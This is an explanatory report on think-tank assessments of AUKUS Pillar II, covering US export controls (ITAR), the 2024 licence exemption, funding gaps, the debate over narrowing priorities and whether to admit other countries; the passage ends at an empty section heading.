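# Think-tank assessments of AUKUS Pillar II: CSIS, CNAS, USSC and ASPI

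## What AUKUS Pillar II is, and who the four institutes are

AUKUS is a security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced on 15 September 2021. It has two parts. Pillar I is a programme to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines with conventional weapons. Pillar II is cooperation on other advanced military capabilities, including artificial intelligence (AI), underwater drones and hypersonic missiles. Four policy institutes have assessed Pillar II repeatedly since 2023. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) are in Washington. The United States Studies Centre (USSC) is at the University of Sydney, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) is in Canberra.

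The founding document, the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden, Prime Minister Scott Morrison of Australia* (2021), calls the submarines the first initiative under AUKUS and gives officials 18 months to find an "optimal pathway" to them. Two sentences near the end cover what became Pillar II, naming four areas: cyber capabilities, AI, quantum technologies and "additional undersea capabilities". In April 2022 the governments added four more, including innovation and information sharing, which concern how the three defence establishments work rather than any particular technology. Each area has its own trilateral working group, or workstream, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022) gives the purpose of each.

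| Workstream | Start | Purpose as of April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Undersea capabilities | September 2021 | Autonomous underwater vehicles, with first trials in 2023 |
| Quantum technologies | September 2021 | Positioning, navigation and timing first, with trials over three years |
| AI and autonomy | September 2021 | Faster and more precise decisions; defence against AI-enabled threats |
| Advanced cyber | September 2021 | Protection of critical communications and operations systems |
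| Hypersonic and counter-hypersonic capabilities | April 2022 | Faster development of very fast, manoeuvrable missiles and of defences against them |
| Electronic warfare | April 2022 | Shared tools and techniques for operating where an enemy disrupts radio and radar |
| Innovation | April 2022 | Quicker military use of commercial technology |
| Information sharing | April 2022 | Quicker exchange of sensitive information, first of all for the other workstreams |

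The AI and autonomy workstream initially aimed to get autonomous and AI-enabled systems into service sooner and to keep them working when an enemy interferes with them. Its first public result was a trial in Britain in April 2023. According to a United States Studies Centre explainer published later that year, a swarm of uncrewed vehicles found and tracked military targets while the partners retrained the AI models in flight and exchanged them with one another. In December 2023, the three governments announced that they had demonstrated common algorithms on P-8A maritime patrol aircraft to process data from each country's sonobuoys, the floating sensors that aircraft drop to listen for submarines.

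The emphasis has since moved towards the short term. The 2022 fact sheet promised "generation-after-next" quantum capabilities. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Advanced Capabilities* now describes a mission with "a particular focus on near-term warfighting objectives". Two events of autumn 2026 fit that description. Rafidiarimanda (2026), in *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*, describes a torpedo launch from a British underwater drone, and the Australian Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026) announced an exercise in San Diego.

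### Why Pillar II is hard to assess from outside

The governments published a plan with dates for Pillar I, the "optimal pathway", in March 2023. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) says that Britain intends to deliver its first submarine of the new class in the late 2030s and that Australia plans to deliver its own in the early 2040s. Outsiders can judge the governments' progress against those dates. The governments have published no such plan for Pillar II, and CSIS's *AUKUS Pillar Two*, a brief from 2023, says that the leaders did not even mention Pillar II when they announced the pathway.

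Secrecy widens the gap. *AUKUS Pillar 2 (Advanced Capabilities)* (Nicastro 2024), a background report for the US Congress, notes that each working group may operate differently and that the public may hear little about its work. The defence ministers said in December 2023 that many of the activities remained classified. In mid-2023, the United States Studies Centre reviewed the eight areas and found no announcements on electronic warfare or cyber since the governments had listed them, so outsiders could not tell whether the groups were inactive or were working without publicity.

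Pillar II has also lacked its own budget for most of its existence. The same explainer calls its funding "opaque at best". Australia had set aside A$151.6 million over four years without stating its purpose. The US Department of Defense had requested US$25 million for five projects, including US$10 million for underwater vehicle payloads and US$5 million for a cloud-based hub for AI development. Britain had announced no funding. NATO, by contrast, can pay for joint technology out of common funds.

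Later American figures are clearer but still incomplete. Nicastro records that Congress granted half of the US$25 million and added US$14.7 million for "AUKUS and coalition warfare" under a separate programme, and that the administration requested about US$79.8 million for fiscal year 2025. These sums are a minimum, because other parts of the defence budget can pay for Pillar II work, most obviously on hypersonic missiles, without carrying the AUKUS name.

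Australia's early allocation to Pillar II was about A$38 million a year, a small fraction of its planned spending on submarines. Breaking Defense's *Australia unveils $45.2 billion defense budget with ramp up in AUKUS spending* (2026) reports a forecast of A$71 billion to A$96 billion for the submarines and their infrastructure up to 2036, or at least A$7 billion a year on average. The two figures cover different years, but no plausible adjustment for that would close the gap.

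The institutes have therefore had to use whatever evidence they could get. The USSC explainer lists official announcements, bills and budget lines. CSIS drew on testimony to Congress and on concerns that officials from the partner countries had voiced in private. ASPI's main report of 2024 draws on contact with more than 170 organisations, many of them companies. Each method has its bias. Companies, for example, know much more about the delays they suffer than about what the working groups have achieved in secret.

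### ITAR, NOFORN and interoperability

Three terms recur throughout the institutes' work, and the CSIS brief has a concrete case for each.

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are the US rules that control exports of defence articles, services and technical data. By default, a company needs State Department approval to send a controlled item abroad, and the foreign recipient needs further approval to pass it on. CSIS describes a British submarine that could not dock for maintenance until the State Department had approved one ITAR-controlled component. Since 2024, the AUKUS licence exemption has removed the need for a licence in many cases.

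Two groups of engineers at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida update the electronic-warfare systems of the F-35 fighter, one for American aircraft and the other for British and Australian aircraft. In 2023 the two groups could hardly work together. CSIS said this was because much American electronic-warfare technology was marked NOFORN, which bars the release of US information to any foreign national, including allies.

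Interoperability is the ability of different countries' forces and systems to work together and exchange data. Buying the same equipment does not guarantee it. Australia and the United States both fly the F-35, yet at the time of the brief Australian crews were not allowed to repair, refuel or rearm American ones. An airfield that hosted both needed roughly twice the support staff and equipment.

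### The four institutes

CSIS is a private non-profit institute. Defence manufacturers and governments have long donated to both CSIS and CNAS. CSIS used its general funds for its 2023 brief, which had no direct sponsor. Pratt Industries, a packaging company, funded its 2025 report. The 2023 brief also shows how close such institutes are to government. One of its three authors was a military fellow, and a disclaimer separates their opinions from the positions of the US Air Force, the US Department of Defense and the British Ministry of Defence.

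CNAS's tie to government is Kurt Campbell, who co-founded the centre in 2007 and became one of the architects of AUKUS as a senior official in the Biden administration. In April 2024, when he was Deputy Secretary of State, he spoke at a CNAS event on the partnership. Formal statements on AUKUS usually avoid naming a threat, but Nicastro quotes Campbell as seeing "enormous implications in a variety of scenarios", including one in the Taiwan Strait. Because so little on the subject is public, such an event can be as useful as a report, though it gives an official a friendly platform. CNAS also publishes on AI and military competition more broadly, in reports such as *Understanding China's AI Strategy*.

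The University of Sydney and the American Australian Association founded the USSC in 2006 with help from the Australian government. The centre has published explainers and longer reports on Pillar II, focusing particularly on US export law. Tom Corben and William Greenwalt wrote its main early report on Australia's experience with ITAR.

ASPI is the closest of the four institutes to government. The Australian Government set it up in 2001 to provide fresh ideas on defence and strategic policy, and Information Age's *China now leads 90pc of critical tech research* calls it "government-backed". It is a company with its own council and says it has full editorial independence. Its work on Pillar II ranges from data and long reports to short commentary on its website, The Strategist.

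Henneke and Stephens (2024) disclose in *AUKUS Pillar 2 critical pathways* that Raytheon Australia and Leidos, two large defence contractors, paid for part of the work. Both companies also contributed time and insights, so they were sources as well as funders. The funding is a reason to read the report with care, as some of the recommendations would suit the two companies, such as more public money for research and subsidised facilities for classified work. But it does not explain everything in the report, since Henneke and Stephens also warn the Department of Defence against listening mainly to the companies it already knows, and urge it to seek out smaller firms.

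Three of the institutes are also linked, less visibly, through Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy. He co-wrote the USSC report on ITAR, the CSIS brief quotes him twice criticizing the same regulations, and Henneke and Stephens thank him for his help. The three institutes' agreement that American export rules were an obstacle is therefore weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

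### ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker

The institutes also share a starting point, which is China's lead in research on most of the relevant technologies. In June 2023 ASPI added seven technologies relevant to AUKUS to its Critical Technology Tracker, a database of research output by country. ASPI's *AUKUS relevant technologies* (2023) then compared countries across 23 technologies relevant to Pillar II and found China ahead in 19. In the detection and tracking of hypersonic missiles, China accounted for 73.3 per cent of the leading research and the three AUKUS countries together for 18.7 per cent. In autonomous underwater vehicles, the shares were 56.9 and 14.3 per cent, and the top ten research institutions were all Chinese.

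For the tracker, ASPI collected 2.2 million papers published from 2018 to 2022 and analysed the most-cited 10 per cent. It divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so each author of a five-author paper earned a fifth for their country. A country "leads" a technology if it has the largest share of this high-impact research.

China led in 19 of the 23 technologies when countries were compared individually. When the AUKUS partners were counted together, they came first in eight, including advanced robotics, quantum computing and natural language processing, and second to China in the other 15. The combined result is less alarming than the headline figure and a better argument for pooling research. CSIS missed this distinction when it wrote that China was ahead of "the United States and its allies" in 19 of the 23. ASPI also chose which technologies to include and gave each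 one equal weight. Seven fell under undersea capabilities and two under electronic warfare, so a different list could have produced a different score.

Publishing research is only an early step towards putting weapons into service. ASPI itself wrote that turning research into technology also takes investment, manufacturing and suitable regulation, and that some countries lead in papers because they are trying to catch up. ASPI justifies using papers partly by their link to patents, since 80 per cent of the most-cited 0.01 per cent of papers appear in patents, as do 40 per cent of the top 1 per cent. However, the tracker counts the top 10 per cent, where the link is presumably weaker. It also omits research that armed forces keep secret. Some of its results would look odd as a ranking of military strength. In the 2026 edition, for example, Iran ranks third in the world for research on air-independent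 propulsion, which lets non-nuclear submarines stay submerged for weeks.

The tracker is more persuasive as a measure of direction, and the direction has not changed. Information Age reported that the 2024 edition had China leading in 57 of 64 technologies, compared with three in 2003–2007. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, published in The Strategist in March 2026, presented the latest edition, which puts China first in 69 of 74 technologies for 2021–2025, up from 66 a year earlier. ASPI sees a high risk of monopoly in 41 of them, meaning that China publishes more than three times as much high-impact research as the next country and has at least eight of the top ten institutions.

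The 69 of 74 figure covers many civilian fields and does not update the 19 of 23 figure, but individual technologies can be compared across editions. In 2023 the AUKUS countries together led in advanced robotics and in the operation of autonomous systems, and ASPI rated the risk of monopoly in both as low. By 2026 ASPI rated both risks as high, and China had overtaken the United States in natural language processing. The number of technologies in which Britain ranked in the top five had fallen from 48 to 40 in a single year.

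ASPI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* says the tracker will add the next year's papers in June 2027 and will also expand to cover patents, which would bring it a step closer to measuring usable technology. In 2023, ASPI decided against including patents because it could not reliably establish which country owned them.

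## 2023–2024: the case against US export controls, and the reform that followed

In 2023 the institutes mostly blamed American export controls for holding Pillar II back. The fullest version of the argument is *Breaking the barriers*, which William Greenwalt and Tom Corben wrote for the United States Studies Centre in May 2023. They interviewed officials, companies and experts in all three countries and quote many of them anonymously.

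Their main complaint is that ITAR makes too few distinctions between buyers and between goods. They argue that in 2023 it put Australia on much the same legal footing as Serbia, apart from a few special arrangements that companies seldom used. The State Department replied that it handled British and Australian requests faster than anyone else's, but no law required it to. ITAR also does not grade items by importance, so a bolt with a military serial number falls under the same rules as the armour of an Abrams tank, even if shops sell the identical bolt to civilians.

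American control also extends to foreign products that contain any ITAR-controlled part or know-how, an effect that companies call the "ITAR taint". However small the American share, the maker needs State Department approval for each later transfer. Even an engineer's informal advice can trigger this requirement. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, Britain and other allies gave the United States technology for countering improvised bombs without conditions. Once Americans had modified it, the allies needed a State Department licence to get it back.

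The two authors say some Australian companies therefore keep Americans out of their projects. Anduril Australia developed the Ghost Shark, a large underwater drone, without US design input, although US Navy engineers could probably have improved it. Other companies refuse to offer their technology to the Pentagon. This avoidance is the most important part of the case for Pillar II, and the hardest to check, because companies that stay away file no licence applications that could be counted.

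### Why earlier reforms failed

Canada has had an exemption since 1941. The State Department suspended it in 1999, after investigators found that controlled goods had reached China, Iran and Pakistan through Canada. In 2000 Congress required any other country wanting an exemption to have a binding agreement with the United States and comparable export controls of its own.

The Bush administration then signed treaties with Britain and Australia in 2007, which took effect in 2012 and 2013 respectively. They allowed licence-free trade within "approved communities" of vetted companies. But in 2010 Congress added its own restrictions and barred later administrations from changing the arrangements without a new law. Few companies used the treaties, and one person interviewed by the United States Studies Centre called them "completely useless".

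Two later attempts did little better. In the defence act for 2017, Congress added both countries to the National Technology and Industrial Base, a legal grouping meant to integrate allied defence industries. Its sponsors sat on the armed services committees, which have little power over export controls. The State Department and the foreign affairs committees are responsible for those controls, and the department opposed even discussing them in that setting. In 2022 the State Department tried a general licence, a standing permission that companies can use without applying each time. It covered only the maintenance, repair and storage of existing equipment, so it could not be used for the joint development that Pillar II is for.

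Greenwalt and Corben wanted President Biden to issue an executive order, and Congress to back it with legislation. The order would create general licences for the Pillar II technologies and leave jointly developed knowledge under the law of the country that produced it. To address the ITAR taint, it would also set a minimum American contribution below which the regulations would not apply.

### What CSIS, CNAS and ASPI added in July 2023

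CSIS agreed about ITAR but thought poor information sharing was "perhaps the key impediment". Its main example was the divide between the F-35 engineering teams in Florida. It proposed a new marking, "Releasable to AUKUS Nations", to replace the NOFORN label that officials often apply by default. It also proposed common software standards, so that one country's updates would work on another's equipment, and an AUKUS visa for skilled workers.

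On AI, CSIS recommended a separate working group on integration that would cut across the existing groups. Britain and the United States had each published a military AI strategy in 2022 and were carrying them out largely separately. AI systems can fail in ways their makers do not foresee, and these failures are harder to trace once the systems are connected to others. CSIS therefore wanted the partners to agree on technical and safety requirements before building anything. The partners could take both steps without waiting for a change to ITAR.

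CSIS says in its brief that Britain spends at least half a billion dollars a year on complying with ITAR, nearly 1 per cent of its defence budget, but this figure is less certain than it looks. In *The trojan submarine*, an article in a University of Liège journal, Esau (2024) gives the sum as half a billion pounds and says only that the British defence ministry "once claimed" it. His source is a 2019 report by Greenwalt.

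Curtis of CNAS, Bassi of ASPI and their co-author Ryan spread the responsibility more widely. In Just Security's *AUKUS Is More Than Submarines*, they warned that export controls would be an "insurmountable obstacle" unless American officials supported the project. They also wrote that Australia lacked the skilled workforce, and that Australia and Britain had yet to prove they could handle something so complex. They suggested incentives for companies to work with partners in friendly countries, even if this cost more at first. They saw sustaining political will over decades as the biggest obstacle. The article gives little detail on how to make any of these changes, especially in Britain.

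### From the defence act to the exemption

Congress took up the question in mid-2023. *AUKUS enablers*, Greenwalt and Corben's follow-up report of August 2024, describes two camps. Leading Republicans thought British and Australian controls were already good enough and proposed an exemption with almost no conditions. The Biden administration and senior Democrats wanted both countries to tighten their laws first. They cited the United States' struggle to extradite from Australia a former US Marine pilot accused of training Chinese military pilots.

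The second camp largely won. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2024, which Congress passed in December 2023, allowed an exemption for each country if its export controls were "comparable" to the American ones and it gave the United States a similar exemption in return. The president can suspend the arrangement to protect vital national security or foreign policy interests.

Australia passed two acts in 2024. One made it an offence to do any of three things without a permit: give controlled technology to certain foreigners inside Australia, pass on sensitive goods previously exported from Australia, or provide services connected with military goods to foreigners abroad. In return, the government expected that exporters would no longer need about 900 permits a year for trade with the US and UK, covering goods worth A$5 billion.

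Britain introduced a general licence for AUKUS trade. Esau adds that it began to require government approval before companies released ITAR-controlled material to foreign entities, even inside Britain, and made it easier to prosecute people who leaked such material. He suspects that British reluctance explains why the State Department missed its first deadline for approving Britain's and Australia's controls, in April 2024.

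The US Department of Commerce, which controls dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) and some less sensitive military items, moved faster than the State Department. In April 2024 it accepted Australia's and the UK's export controls as comparable and dropped licence requirements that had produced about 1,800 licences a year. The State Department (2024) certified both countries and then published its own rule on 20 August. The AUKUS licence exemption took effect on 1 September.

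### How the exemption works

Suppose an American manufacturer wants to send an Australian company the drawings for a sonar array that will go on an underwater drone.

The manufacturer first has to check that the recipient is an authorised user, because the exemption covers no one else. The Australian company must have enrolled through its own government, and the State Department must have confirmed it. If the company has not enrolled, the manufacturer needs a licence or another exemption, even for harmless drawings.

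The manufacturer next checks the array itself, following a procedure set out in slides from BIS, the export-control bureau of the US Department of Commerce. It finds the paragraph that describes the array in the US Munitions List, the list of everything under ITAR, then looks for that paragraph on the Excluded Technologies List to see whether the exclusion applies. The sample entry in the slides concerns certain underwater acoustic systems and "directly related technical data and defense services". If the array fits that description, the exclusion also covers its drawings.

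In that case the manufacturer must apply for a licence. The law provides for faster decisions for allies, with deadlines of 30 or 45 days according to PolicyRisk, an automated summary of US rules. If the array is not on the list, the manufacturer can send the drawings without applying, as long as it meets the exemption's other conditions and keeps records.

Even then the drawings remain under ITAR. The Australian company would still need American approval to share them with a partner in Japan, for example. Greenwalt and Corben warn that many companies confuse "licence-free" with "ITAR-free" and underestimate the paperwork that remains.

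### How much trade the exemption covers

Greenwalt and Corben reported that the reforms would remove the need for licences for 70 to 80 per cent of defence trade between the partners. They are inconsistent about what the range measures, in one place giving it as 70 per cent of Australian–American trade by volume and 80 per cent by value. The Australian Government statement they quote is clearer, and applies each figure to a different set of regulations.

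The State Department (2025) later gave a figure of about 18 per cent in the final version of the rule, published on 30 December 2025. DLA Piper's *Department of State publishes final rule finalizing AUKUS defense trade ITAR exemption* (2026) reports this figure as a share of licence requests over three months.

| Figure | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70% | Australian Government, 2024 | US defence exports to Australia under ITAR that would no longer need a licence |
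| Over 80% | Australian Government, 2024 | US exports to Australia under the Commerce Department's rules that would no longer need a licence |
| About 18% | State Department, December 2025 | Licence requests for Australia and Britain that the Excluded Technologies List makes ineligible |

The Australian figures are forecasts of a share of trade, while the American one is a share of applications, in which a request for a bracket counts as much as a request for a missile part. The American figure also leaves out requests that fail for other reasons, such as a recipient who is not an authorised user. Subtracting 18 from 100 therefore does not show that the exemption did better than forecast.

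All three figures also exclude Foreign Military Sales, through which Australia gets most of its American equipment. The US government is the seller in these deals, and ITAR does not cover them. Esau puts their share at more than 90 per cent, citing the US Department of Defense. If so, the ITAR exemption can apply directly to less than a tenth of American defence exports to Australia. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service (2026) that the department was not changing the Foreign Military Sales process for the two allies.

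### What the list leaves out

The excluded items matter out of proportion to their share of trade. A single excluded component can bring a whole system back under licensing, even if the other 90 per cent is exempt. Greenwalt and Corben's summary was that the free-trade zone would be "AUKUS by country, but not by technology". They estimated that most of the excluded items were on the list because of international agreements against the spread of weapons, and the rest because of national policy. Companies worried most about the Missile Technology Control Regime, which also restricts large drones. Companies and officials told Greenwalt and Corben that many Pillar II projects would need these technologies.

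US officials answered that companies could still get licences for listed items and that the list was only a starting point. It has changed less than that suggests:

- **August 2024:** Between the draft and the first binding rule, the State Department removed some technology, according to Crowell's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Amendments to Implement the AUKUS Exemption*. Export Compliance Daily's *State Dept. Publishes AUKUS Rule Ahead of ‘License Free’ Defense Trade* (2024) mentions a narrower missile-related exclusion for some drone equipment.
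- **July 2025:** Industry groups were still asking for removals, as Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS Nations Should Exempt More Tech From Trade Controls, Researcher Says* (2025) reported. Corben complained that the controls could decide whether an Australian technician was "even allowed to look at that technology".
- **August 2025:** The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* amendment created a separate licence exemption for certain activities with uncrewed underwater vehicles.
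- **December 2025:** Law and accounting firms disagree about the final rule. KPMG (2025) wrote that it updated the list. Hogan Lovells' *US Department of State issues final rule implementing AUKUS exemptions* states that it did not modify the list and that the department will review it every year for five years.

Hogan Lovells is probably right, since its account is more specific. If so, the most important complaint about the exemption was still unresolved at the start of 2026. The final rule did add another exemption, for moving equipment in support of the three countries' armed forces, which should help with maintenance and operations more than with new technology.

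### What companies told ASPI

Henneke and Stephens published ASPI's report in May 2024, after Congress had acted but before the exemption took effect. They gathered views through surveys, conversations, trade shows and workshops, and studied three companies in depth. Because they spoke mainly to Australians, they found problems that the Washington debate had missed.

Familiar complaints included approvals to share technical data that added months or years to joint projects, and meetings that could take six months to arrange. Several companies had spent time and money on a project with an American partner before the deal collapsed because a key component turned out to be NOFORN. Henneke and Stephens doubted that new rules would fix this, because officials face much harsher punishment for classifying too little than for classifying too much.

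Australia's own export control system also drew criticism. One small company checked the defence export office's website to see whether it needed a licence for a sale, and the guidance suggested it did not. More than two years later, the border force sent it two violation letters. Each agency blamed the other, and they refused to meet the company together. Staff at the programme that vets defence companies knew of no plans to align their work with the American system.

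Many small companies also saw the reform as a threat. They depend on selling quickly to customers in many countries, and they feared losing those customers because of stricter Australian controls. The reform would open the US market to them, but their competitors there get generous government support. The companies also lacked the money and specialists to comply, and Henneke and Stephens doubted that Australia had enough of these specialists.

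Most of the report's 12 recommendations therefore concern Australia. They include giving the government's export and security offices more staff and expertise, regulating dual-use technology separately from weapons, subsidising shared facilities for classified work, helping companies to raise capital, and spending more on early research. Australia's spending on its defence science agency was less than 5 per cent of its equipment acquisition budget, while US spending on early-stage research was nearly 40 per cent of procurement spending. The comparison may exaggerate the gap because the Australian figure covers only one agency, while the US figure covers a whole category of spending.

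Henneke and Stephens also advised the partners to start joint projects at once, with a small test case in each technology, and to fix the rules as problems arose. They described Adarga, a company that planned to test its AI tools on unclassified data outside ITAR before moving on to sensitive material. This advice fits poorly with the United States Studies Centre's claim that Pillar II could not succeed without ITAR reform.

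### Was ITAR the right target?

Esau rejects that claim outright and calls the campaign for relief from ITAR a "trojan horse". He argues that companies and governments in Britain and Australia had wanted relief for commercial reasons since the 1990s, and that AUKUS gave them a better justification.

Part of his case is that ITAR was less of a burden than its critics claimed. Earlier reforms had cut British licence requests by two-thirds and Australian ones by half. By the time he wrote, the average application took just under 40 days, and British and Australian ones usually took less. This makes the new deadlines of 30 and 45 days look like a modest improvement.

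Esau also doubts that an exemption leads to joint innovation. Canada has had one for decades, yet its defence industry mainly makes parts for American systems, and technical data still needs approval. AI and quantum technology come largely from commercial companies, whose work often falls outside ITAR. He thinks political will, classification and procurement matter more for Pillar II.

Finally, he argues that the reform extended American control. Australia and Britain had to rewrite their laws to satisfy the State Department, which also decides who counts as an authorised user and can withdraw the privilege. He concludes that an ally can have an exemption or an independent export policy, "but not both".

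The two sides hardly differ on this last point. Greenwalt and Corben also objected that Washington had become the gatekeeper, and they feared that Australia had created a taint of its own. Australian officials promised that the new controls on retransferring goods would expire after months rather than decades, but had not yet published the details.

The evidence on delays is harder to reconcile, but an average of 40 days for one licence is consistent with companies waiting six months, since a project can need many approvals in sequence and some kinds take longer than others. The average also excludes companies that never applied. Esau acknowledges that small firms and international supply chains have a real grievance, though he sees it as a commercial problem rather than a problem for AUKUS. He separates the two too sharply, because the institutes wanted Pillar II to draw on these firms.

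His point about AI is stronger, but a commercial model may be free of ITAR only until someone adapts it for a weapon or a military sensor, which is the stage at which Pillar II is supposed to help. He accepts that hypersonic missiles and electronic warfare depend heavily on ITAR. The sonar example suggests that some undersea work does too.

The early record supports Esau on the main question. The drone-swarm trial and the shared sonobuoy software of 2023 both came before the exemption, so governments could evidently cooperate under the old rules, at least in trials they ran themselves. The institutes showed that ITAR discouraged companies from developing and selling military technology together, which is a narrower finding than they claimed. The 2024 reform eased the trade in ordinary equipment but left much of that problem in place.

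## 2025 to early 2026: the call for fewer priorities

In June 2025, nine months after the AUKUS licence exemption took effect, the main complaint about Pillar II shifted from its rules to its purpose. In *AUKUS Pillar II Is Failing in Its Mission*, Dean and Nason (2025) called Pillar II "a solution in search of a problem". Both are at the United States Studies Centre, and Peter Dean had helped lead the secretariat of Australia's 2023 Defence Strategic Review. They considered the export reforms essential, but pointed out that new rules do not put equipment into service.

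Their main argument is that officials listed the eight areas without first agreeing which military problems they wanted to solve together. Each country had different concerns, so officials had no common basis for deciding what to drop.

Pillar II also had no budget line at any stage between early research and purchase. The governments took three years to decide that it would draw on existing programmes, and the only near-term money labelled AUKUS was for a recent innovation contest. Companies and universities had expected new funding and could not tell where any would go. Dean and Nason proposed a common fund, in which the contributing countries would share the resulting intellectual property.

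They contrast this with Pillar I, which has a plan running to 2053 and an Australian agency of more than 550 people. The British defence ministry had replaced its entire Pillar II team, the Pentagon's post of AUKUS adviser was vacant, and Australia had no counterpart to Stephen Lovegrove, the British prime minister's special representative for AUKUS. The comparison is useful but does not isolate a cause. The submarine programme has a clear goal, but it also has far more money, staff and ministerial attention, and any of these could explain why it has moved faster.

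Dean and Nason wanted the partners to deliver one to three flagship programmes, using technologies that were about to enter regular procurement. They did not name any programmes.

Ian Langford, executive director of Security & Defence PLUS, gave a harsher verdict in the organisation's *AUKUS Pillar II is not delivering on its promise* (2025), saying that Pillar II had produced no demonstrator and no deployed prototype. Pillar II's results are modest for four years of work by three governments, but Langford overstates the problem. The partners had demonstrated their shared sonobuoy software on patrol aircraft in 2023, and Dean and Nason describe it as fielded.

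The Pentagon began a review of AUKUS in the same month as Dean and Nason's article, and CNAS responded with a similar case. CNAS's *The Pentagon’s AUKUS Review is an Opportunity* (2025) is a short commentary, which Just Security published in full. One of its two authors had negotiated the AUKUS legislation in the US Senate, and the other had handled defence industrial strategy at the National Security Council. They blamed Pillar II's problems on slow regulation, too little public money and a weak link to the capabilities that mattered most. They wanted the review to identify requirements that all three countries shared, even if that meant pursuing fewer technologies. They also expected a clearer list to attract private investment, but did not say what should be on it.

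CNAS has published commentary of this kind on Pillar II and held events, such as a public conversation with Tanya Monro, Australia's Chief Defence Scientist, but has not produced a full report. The Pentagon's review ended in December 2025 with a promise of faster delivery, according to Naval Today's *AUKUS goes full steam ahead as partners shift from review to delivery* (2025).

### What CSIS wanted to keep

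Abraham Denmark and Charles Edel were more specific in CSIS's *The AUKUS Inflection*, published in August 2025. Denmark had been senior AUKUS adviser to the US defence secretary, apparently the post that Dean and Nason found vacant. He and Edel acknowledged some successful experiments and exercises but wrote that the three countries had yet to produce a new trilateral capability that would strengthen deterrence.

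Their two main reasons were that the governments had concentrated on an "innovation ecosystem", meaning better conditions for companies and researchers to work together, instead of on particular weapons or systems, and that they had widened Pillar II before it produced results. The first criticism partly applies to the institutes too. CSIS's 2023 brief mostly asked for better conditions, such as an AUKUS visa. The 2025 report still counts export reform as a significant success and still calls for the visa.

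CSIS recommended that leaders in the three countries, with advice from their armed forces, choose fewer areas based on needs the countries share despite their different geography. It suggested autonomy, long-range strike and integrated air defence, which links sensors, command systems and interceptors into one network.

To support its case for autonomy, CSIS cites Maritime Big Play, an October 2024 exercise in which the partners tested and operated uncrewed maritime systems together. For long-range strike, it cites a November 2024 agreement that lets the partners use one another's test ranges and share technical information on hypersonic missiles. For air defence, which has less trilateral work behind it, CSIS points to Australia's existing cooperation with American missile defence, a British defence review that called for better protection, and the growing number of US forces in Australia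 that would need it. It also sees an opening in Golden Dome, President Trump's proposed missile shield.

Funding was very uneven. The 2025 Maritime Innovation Challenge offered up to $8 million and consisted of three parallel contests, one for each country's defence innovation agency. The hypersonics project had a pool of $252 million and a schedule of six test campaigns by 2028. Missile tests naturally cost more than a contest for companies, but the governments had still put little into autonomy through this route, less than a thirtieth of the hypersonics pool.

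The hypersonics project got its money and its timetable while Pillar II still had all eight workstreams. Having that many evidently did not stop one project from being well funded, so cutting some may achieve little unless the remaining ones are funded.

Denmark and Edel wanted leaders to quickly pick two or three "marquee" capabilities within the three areas. They did not name the capabilities either, so leaders would still have to make most of the choices. Autonomy alone could cover anything from a hand-launched drone to an uncrewed submarine.

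CSIS also called for an open data architecture to let the three countries exchange large amounts of classified and unclassified information in real time. Integrated air defence could hardly work without this shared foundation, because one country's radar might have to guide another's interceptor within seconds. Denmark and Edel suggested that industry create dedicated companies or other mechanisms for the projects. They also wanted the American and Australian leaders to appoint special representatives, and all three governments to publish an annual progress report. They called the six months to about February 2026 critical for Pillar II.

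### ASPI's reply

ASPI responded two days later with *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn’t focused* (2025), published in The Strategist. It agreed with the three areas but saw difficulties in all of them.

Australia needs uncrewed systems with a much longer range than most of those used in Ukraine, and the extra range makes them more expensive. If the price rises too far, Australia will end up with another small, expensive fleet. According to the article, CSIS left its aim on long-range strike unclear. CSIS could mean speeding up existing American weapons, such as the Dark Eagle hypersonic missile, or inviting other countries to contribute to particular projects. Air defence was not one of the eight workstreams, so the partners would have to add it while trying to shorten the list.

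ASPI also complained that the Australian government was putting off buying proven, available interceptors until it had updated its defence spending plan in 2026, a delay that more research would not fix.

In an earlier Strategist article, *AUKUS Pillar Two can deliver fast*, Jason Van der Schyff and Courtney Stewart responded to a report by the Australian Industry Group, a business association. They describe a "valley of death" between research and procurement, where promising technology fails to reach military use. They say joint contests do not solve this problem, because each government still assesses and funds companies through its own system. One project can therefore move at a different speed in each country, which makes common standards harder to settle. The working groups that set priorities also tell industry little about them.

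Their remedy is two dedicated lines in Australia's defence spending plan, one for equipment that can enter service soon and one for supply chains. Each package of equipment would have a named lead, trials every quarter and a date for first use. The government would release money as a project met its milestones, move it elsewhere if the project missed them, and publish a scorecard every quarter.

This was the most practical proposal of 2025, and it would also make Pillar II much easier for outsiders to judge. It would work with any list of priorities, but it does not help anyone choose one. Two Australian budget lines also could not by themselves align the American and British systems.

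### Whether to admit other countries

The institutes disagreed more sharply about membership. The partners had invited Japan, South Korea, Canada and New Zealand to explore joining Pillar II projects. Dean and Nason called this premature because the three partners were already struggling to work together and had not settled their concerns about classified information. They suspected that the Biden administration wanted a legacy in its last months. The Lowy Institute's *AUKUS Pillar II growing too quickly* similarly objects to adding technologies before the earlier ones have advanced.

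CSIS instead argued that the partners had not defined what a new partner must contribute or what it would receive, so candidate countries could not judge whether to join. It said this uncertainty also slowed the three original partners.

ASPI, by contrast, feared that the partners would narrow Pillar II so quickly that they would exclude and offend useful allies. The Strategist noted that Japan had worked with Australia and the United States on missile defence and had taken part in Pillar II exercises with autonomous systems. South Korea could contribute advanced long-range missiles and missile defences. The CNAS commentary treats wider membership as a longer-term matter and AUKUS as a model for later partnerships with Japan, South Korea, India and some NATO members.

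Dean and Nason proposed a compromise in which the four newcomers could join basic and applied research, while the original partners kept the near-term military programmes to themselves. This would limit the security risk, as long as officials did not classify the research too highly at the start. But it fits badly with CSIS's choice of areas, because it would shut Japan and South Korea out of the projects where they could help most. According to ASPI, the two countries have most to offer in missiles and air defence, where their strength is in equipment that already works.

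Admitting them to individual projects would make better use of their strengths, but the export rules would again be an obstacle, because the AUKUS licence exemption does not extend to them. None of these articles explains how a mixed project would deal with those rules.

### Starting from military problems

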